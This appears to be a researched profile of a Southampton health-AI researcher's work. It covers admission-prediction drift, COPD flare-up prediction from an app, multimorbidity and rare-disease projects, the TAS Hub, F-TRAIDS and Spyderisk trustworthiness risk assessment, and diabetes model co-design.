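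The change was clearer in the SHAP shares, where breathing rate and the way patients arrived became more important and the recorded complaint less so. The complaint became less important partly because the hospital's system had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff often entered "unwell adult" and recorded the respiratory symptoms in a different field.

Duckworth and colleagues suggested that the method could also give early warning of new diseases, because the importance of breathing rate to the model peaked in December 2019, around the flu season, and again in March 2020. This finding is much weaker because it comes from one hospital and one winter, and the team identified the peaks after the event. Staff also began recording vital signs more often during the pandemic, which could raise that importance without any change in the patients.

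Duckworth and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot formally detect concept drift, and they had medical histories for only 55% of visits. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, published in July 2026, reports that there is still little research on how drift affects these models. It gives AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 for comparable models, so Southampton's AUROC was respectable but not exceptional.

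### Predicting COPD flare-ups from an app

People with COPD have flare-ups, in which their breathing worsens enough to need extra medicine or emergency care. Early treatment helps, so a few days' warning could be valuable. In *Prediction of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Exacerbation Events* (2022), Chmiel, Burns and colleagues tested whether myCOPD, an app that NHS clinicians prescribe, could provide that warning. Boniface was again the last author, and the team included staff of my mHealth, the company behind the app.

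Users rate their symptoms from 1 (normal for them) to 4 (severe) and complete a longer questionnaire about once a month. The study used 68,139 ratings by 2,374 people from 2017 to 2019 and counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a flare-up. Its models predicted whether a user would have a flare-up within the next three days.

The simplest model used only the latest rating. People who reported a 1 had a 1.7% risk of a flare-up and those who reported a 2 had a 7.2% risk. The best machine learning model also used age, smoking, questionnaire scores and recent history:

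| Model | AUROC | Flare-ups predicted | Correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest rating only | 0.655 | 55% | 76% |
| Machine learning, similar setting | 0.727 | 58% | 75% |
| Machine learning, sensitive setting | 0.727 | 92% | 25% |

At a similar rate of false alarms, machine learning was not significantly better than the one-question rule. Its advantage is that a clinic can adjust it. The sensitive setting detects nearly all flare-ups but also raises an alarm for three-quarters of the reports not followed by one. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the advice is to watch symptoms closely, but would be much harder to justify if each alarm led to a course of steroids or antibiotics.

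The data also have a serious gap because the team removed 24,801 reports from users who did not report again within three days, some of whom may have been too ill to do so. Chmiel and colleagues recommended linking the data to medical records, which would show who had gone to hospital, and adding measurements from devices such as smart inhalers.

*Characterising user engagement with mHealth for chronic disease self-management* (2024) examined how patterns of use of the myCOPD app affect predictions, using data up to October 2022. Glyde, Blythin and colleagues developed separate prediction models in *Exacerbation predictive modelling using real-world data from the myCOPD app* (2024). That project was led from Bristol and did not involve Boniface.

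Boniface is principal investigator of mySmartCOPD, which his profile describes as one of the first national-scale clinical trials of AI for managing a chronic disease. It builds on the feasibility study in BigMedilytics. The profile gives no results, number of participants or completion date. The trial matters because the 2022 study used only past data, so that study could not establish whether people who receive a warning act on it, or whether they then have fewer flare-ups.

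### Long-term illness and rare diseases

MELD-B applies similar methods over a whole lifetime. It aims to find out why some people develop several long-term illnesses before the age of 65, and when prevention would help most. NIHR funded it for 36 months. Simon Fraser, a Southampton public health professor, leads the project, and the University of Southampton lists Boniface among the other researchers. According to Boniface's own profile, he leads AI research on prevention in MELD-B, apparently as a role within Fraser's project.

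The main difficulty is that no single dataset covers enough people for long enough. An earlier project, AI-MELD, had family doctors' records for about 700,000 people, but these contained little about childhood, education or income. It also had data from a study of about 17,000 people born in one week of 1970, which recorded such details every few years. IT Innovation Centre's *AI MELD* describes a plan to find common combinations of illness in the doctors' records, identify people in the 1970 study with the same combinations, and look for causes in their early lives. One weakness is that people born in 1970 may differ from later generations in ways that affect their health.

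MELD-B extends this plan to more datasets. It also includes a Delphi study, the method used in the 2018 consultation on responsible AI, to establish what makes a combination of illnesses burdensome for patients, carers and professionals. Boniface's centre leads the work to obtain the datasets and make them compatible, according to the IT Innovation Centre's *MELD B*, which gives the project's aims but no findings.

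SYNTHEMA deals with rare diseases, where one hospital may have only a few patients and researchers need data from several countries. It uses federated learning and synthetic data to reduce the need to share patient records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own patients' data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones.

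Neither technique guarantees privacy. A model can reveal details of its training data, and a synthetic record may closely resemble a real patient, particularly when few people have the disease. According to his profile, Boniface's role is to develop a partly automated way of assessing these risks before data cross a border. The profile includes no results from this work.

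## Assessing whether AI can be trusted: the TAS Hub and Responsible AI UK, from 2020

A clinical model that predicts well on past records can still fail in use, because staff may ignore it or keep relying on it after it has stopped working. Boniface has worked on both trust, meaning people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness, meaning whether that reliance is justified. He has done this largely through the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which studied robots, vehicles and software that act with limited human control.

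### The TAS Hub and Boniface's roles

The TAS Hub coordinated a £33 million programme funded by UKRI. A team from Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London ran it and worked with six research nodes. According to the University of Southampton, the aim was to develop systems that are "both trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". The university lists Boniface as one of 11 Southampton researchers under the lead researcher, Gopal Ramchurn.

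Boniface's University of Southampton profile gives him two titles at the Hub, Deputy Director and Impact Director. The second is better documented. *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the TAS Hub's programme for a two-day event in London, lists him only as Impact Director and names a professor at King's College London as Deputy Director. The titles don't necessarily conflict, since a hub run by three universities could have had several deputies, or Boniface could have moved between the posts. His profile describes the Impact Director post as current, but this is probably out of date. The AI Standards Hub's *Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn* describes Ramchurn's directorship of the TAS Hub in the past tense, which weakly suggests that the TAS Hub has closed.

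Boniface opened and closed the showcase's first session. In the printed programme he pointed to work on the acceptance of autonomy in healthcare, AI regulation, public engagement, and creative experiences for disabled people. He concluded that the research programme "has shown how autonomous systems can improve lives", make society more inclusive and contribute to a productive economy. On the same page, Ramchurn more cautiously described the event as a look at "early results" and invited visitors to point out gaps.

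The talks and exhibits covered a musical robot for people with disabilities, a robot that helps autistic children understand cause and effect, and a system for assessing patients in emergency departments. The TAS Hub describes each in a line or two, without measurements of its effects. These descriptions are good evidence that the teams built the systems, but they don't show whether the systems improved anyone's life.

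Chris Duckworth, who led the Southampton study of data drift, spoke in two of the health talks. One was about giving the people accountable for medical AI the skills to manage its failures, and the other was about who is responsible for what the AI does.

### F-TRAIDS and the security standard behind it

Boniface led a project called F-TRAIDS. The University of Southampton's *Foundations of a Trustworthiness Risk Assessment Framework for AI Systems (F-TRAIDS)* includes three colleagues with him: Steve Taylor, Mike Surridge and Laura Carmichael, who works on data governance and data protection law. The project lasted five months, according to the IT Innovation Centre's *F-TRAIDS*, which lists Horizon Europe as the funder in one place and the TAS Hub in another. The Hub is more likely, because its website listed F-TRAIDS among its projects for 2022–23.

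The project started from ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risk. An organisation following it lists its important assets, works out which threats could compromise them, and chooses controls that make a threat less likely or reduce the damage. F-TRAIDS aimed to apply the same steps to AI. The main change is that assets can also lose qualities such as explainability, transparency and data quality, which the IT Innovation Centre calls "virtuous attributes". A security assessment might cover whether someone could steal or alter a set of patient records. An F-TRAIDS assessment would also cover whether the records are good enough to train a model, and whether a doctor could understand the model's output.

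Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that predicts, soon after arrival, which emergency patients will need a bed. An assessment might include the following (the example is illustrative and does not come from the project):

| Asset | Quality it needs | Threat to that quality | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patient records | Fairness | People treated elsewhere have no history on file, so they look healthier than they are | Add family doctors' records and check these patients' error rates separately |
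| Information staff enter on arrival | Accuracy | The hospital changes its codes for patients' complaints | Compare new entries with the training data every week |
| The trained model | Reliability | The mix of patients changes after training | Retest the model regularly and retrain it if needed |
| The prediction a doctor sees | Explainability | The doctor cannot tell what produced the figure | Display the inputs that influenced it most |

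The hospital would then estimate how likely and how harmful each threat is, and deal first with those that are both. For example, a change of codes might be very likely but affect only a few predictions. Missing histories might matter more, because the model could repeatedly underestimate the needs of the same group of people. Controls rarely remove a risk completely, so someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

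It is unclear how much of this work F-TRAIDS completed. The University of Southampton reports that the project developed knowledge models and a methodology. The other items on the university's project page read as plans. They include open-source software, demonstrations on representative AI systems, a workshop, a publication and a roadmap for an open community. The page lists no research outputs.

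### How Spyderisk automates the method

F-TRAIDS planned to use Spyderisk, a risk assessment program developed at Southampton. Boniface and four co-authors described how it assesses cybersecurity in a 2024 paper. *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*, written by Senior and Taylor for a workshop in Bologna in October 2025, gives the clearest account of its extension to AI. That work came from a separate European project, THEMIS 5.0, and the paper does not cite F-TRAIDS. It develops the same approach at the same centre, and Taylor worked on both projects, but it should not count as a result of Boniface's project.

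Spyderisk has a drawing screen, a knowledge base and a calculation engine. The process goes like this:

1. The user draws the system, including its data, software, computers, networks and people, and marks how they are connected.
2. The engine searches the drawing for patterns stored in the knowledge base. One pattern consists of a training program connected to the data it learns from. Wherever the engine finds this pair, it adds a threat: if the data lose their integrity, the training program becomes unreliable.
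3. The engine links the threats, because the result of one can be the cause of the next.
4. It estimates how likely each threat is, and the user sets how serious each consequence would be. Together these determine the level of risk.
5. It recommends controls. The user can add them to the drawing and run the calculation again.

Senior and Taylor give an example with four linked threats. Corrupted training data make the training program unreliable, so it produces wrong model parameters (the numbers a model learns). The wrong parameters make the model unreliable, so it makes inaccurate predictions. A team can stop this sequence by validating the model and detecting the wrong parameters before anyone uses the model.

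This is useful because faults in ordinary computer systems can spread to AI. A hospital's security staff might treat a database break-in as a privacy problem, and the data scientists who later train a model on the altered records might never hear of it. Spyderisk includes the database and the AI model in the same diagram, so its engine can trace how the break-in could affect a prediction about a patient.

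The engine calculates likelihoods in repeated passes. Suppose inaccurate predictions have two possible causes: a malicious user who alters the inputs, which is very unlikely, and corrupted training data, which is fairly likely. If the engine processes the malicious user first, it gives inaccurate predictions a low likelihood. When it reaches the corrupted data, it raises that likelihood and passes the change on to anything that depends on the predictions. It stops when no likelihood rises further.

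As described, this rule rates likelihood by the most likely cause alone. Five separate threats of medium likelihood could therefore get the same rating as one, although the chance that at least one of them occurs would usually be higher. The rule is simple and easy to trace, but it may understate the danger to systems that can fail in many ways.

The extension to AI is at an early stage. Senior and Taylor drew mainly on frameworks from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the US standards body NIST. ENISA lists 11 characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST groups them into seven. So far Senior and Taylor have concentrated on two characteristics, accuracy and fairness. They have encoded threats from incorrect or biased training data and from users who tamper with a model's inputs. The additions do not include explainability, one of the qualities F-TRAIDS had named. The work covers only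 machine learning systems, but they plan to include other kinds of AI and to draw on the EU's AI Act.

### Whether trustworthiness can be scored as a risk

A risk rating depends on estimates, which are often poor for AI. NIST acknowledges in its framework that some AI risks matter even though they are difficult to measure. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to know how often its training data become unfair, even if it knows how often its servers fail. Spyderisk also needs starting values for how trustworthy each component is, which is close to what the assessment is supposed to determine, so setting these values too high will make the result too optimistic.

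One reply is that inexact ratings can still be useful, because they help a team put problems in order and require it to write down assumptions that others can challenge. Senior and Taylor add that people who assess a system by hand may consider only some of the threats and may not trace each one's later effects. This is a good argument for automation, but the program can find only the threats that someone has encoded. Their paper does not compare the program's results with those of human experts or with failures in real systems, so it does not show that the program finds more of the threats that matter.

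Improving one quality can also damage another. For example, if a hospital removes patients' postcodes to protect their privacy, its model may become less accurate. A single score for trustworthiness would hide this trade-off. Spyderisk avoids this by rating consequences separately, and Senior and Taylor propose that users test different versions of a system in the program before they change the real one. But the user still decides how serious each consequence is, and a hospital manager and a patient might reasonably disagree.

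Describing failures as threats works well when something sound becomes corrupted, and the new patterns also cover data that were biased from the start. It works less well when a model has good data and does what its designers intended, but they chose the wrong thing to predict. For example, intensive care admission was a poor measure of severe COVID-19 in the oldest patients, and none of the threats encoded so far obviously covers that kind of problem.

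The method therefore seems most useful as a thorough checklist that shows how a fault in one place could reach a patient. It is a much weaker basis for certifying AI, which the experts in the 2018 consultation wanted, at least until someone tests the ratings against real failures.

### Questioning a diabetes model with patients and carers

Boniface also led the COTADS project, which used co-design, meaning that people who would use a system or be affected by it helped to design it. The University of Southampton's *COdesigning Trustworthy Autonomous Diabetes Systems (COTADS)* describes the project's aim as increasing trust in AI for managing diabetes, particularly during life transitions. Moving from a children's clinic to an adult one would be such a transition. People with diabetes, clinicians and data scientists worked together on ways to sort patients by risk.

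The only output on the project's page is a technical paper. *Explainable Machine Learning for Real-Time Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia Prediction* (Duckworth, Guy and colleagues, 2022) is about using continuous glucose monitoring to predict when a person's blood glucose will fall too low or rise too high. Boniface was the last of the eight authors.

All eight also contributed to a study of co-design. *Computational notebooks as co-design tools* (Ayobi, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people without technical training could help shape a model while its design was still open to change. The participants were young adults with diabetes, family carers and clinicians. Boniface was the tenth of 11 authors, and the team presented the paper at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers.

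Data scientists use computational notebooks, which combine written explanation, short blocks of working code, and the charts the code produces, to develop models. In the workshops, participants used a notebook to explore an example model that predicted a health risk in diabetes care, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. A notebook can make a model easier to question than a finished app does, because it shows the data and the steps leading to a prediction. For example, a carer who doubted a prediction could look at the readings behind it and ask the data scientist why the model had treated them as a warning.

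Participants particularly valued the interactive charts. According to Ayobi and colleagues, the charts helped people from different backgrounds learn together and think through the model's possible benefits and harms. Participants also made fictional "feature importance" plots to highlight care needs. A real plot ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its predictions, much as SHAP did for the emergency department models. In a fictional one, participants can give the greatest influence to whatever they think matters. A young adult might draw a long bar for exam stress, which a hospital record is unlikely to include.

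This turns a general complaint, such as "the model doesn't understand my life", into a request a data scientist can investigate. It cannot settle whether the model should change, because an input that matters greatly to a patient may not improve the predictions, or the hospital may have no reliable way to record it.

The format also caused problems. Some participants had difficulty running the blocks of code, and the groups had to manage unequal knowledge and power, which are harder to fix than the code. A clinician knows more medicine than a patient, the data scientist knows more about the model than either, and a young person may not want to contradict a doctor in front of others. The evidence comes from workshops and interviews, so it can show what participants found helpful or difficult, but not whether a model designed this way makes better predictions or improves anyone's health.

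A related study suggests that co-design is most useful when it can overturn the researchers' plans. In *Co-designing opportunities for Human-Centred Machine Learning*, Stawarz, Katz and colleagues (2023) looked for ways machine learning could help with the hundreds of decisions that people with type 1 diabetes make each day. The 15 participants trusted their own knowledge, and the team had to reconsider its assumptions about what participants needed. Boniface was not involved, but three of the researchers also worked on the notebook study.

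This matters for COTADS because a workshop that makes patients more willing to follow an unreliable model makes them less safe. Such a project therefore needs evidence about the model's performance as well as people's confidence in it.

### His connection with Responsible AI UK

Boniface has no documented role in Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national programme that Southampton has led since 2023. The programme funds research, training and public engagement on the responsible use of AI. UKRI awarded it £31 million, according to the University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), but the programme's first annual report, *Vision to Reality*, gives the investment as £35 million. The difference may be extra money that UKRI provided for some projects.

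That report names 16 leaders and the teams of 29 research and training projects, and Boniface is not among them. The University of Southampton's page on the programme, *AI UK*, lists Ramchurn, Wendy Hall and Shoaib Ehsan as its Southampton staff. The next annual report, from RAi UK (2025), does not mention Boniface, but it doesn't give full teams for the newer projects, so he could have had a minor part in one of them. It also lists a project called TRAIS without explaining it, but the similar name is not evidence of a link with F-TRAIDS.

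His connection to RAi UK is therefore institutional, as he works at the university that leads it and held a senior post in the TAS Hub, which helped to prepare for it. Ramchurn, who directed the Hub, became RAi UK's chief executive, and several other Hub leaders also took senior roles there. According to RAi UK, the Hub commissioned projects in April 2023, a month before RAi UK began, to lead into the new programme's research. They included studies of robots that behave like attentive listeners and of whether people would act on legal advice written by AI.
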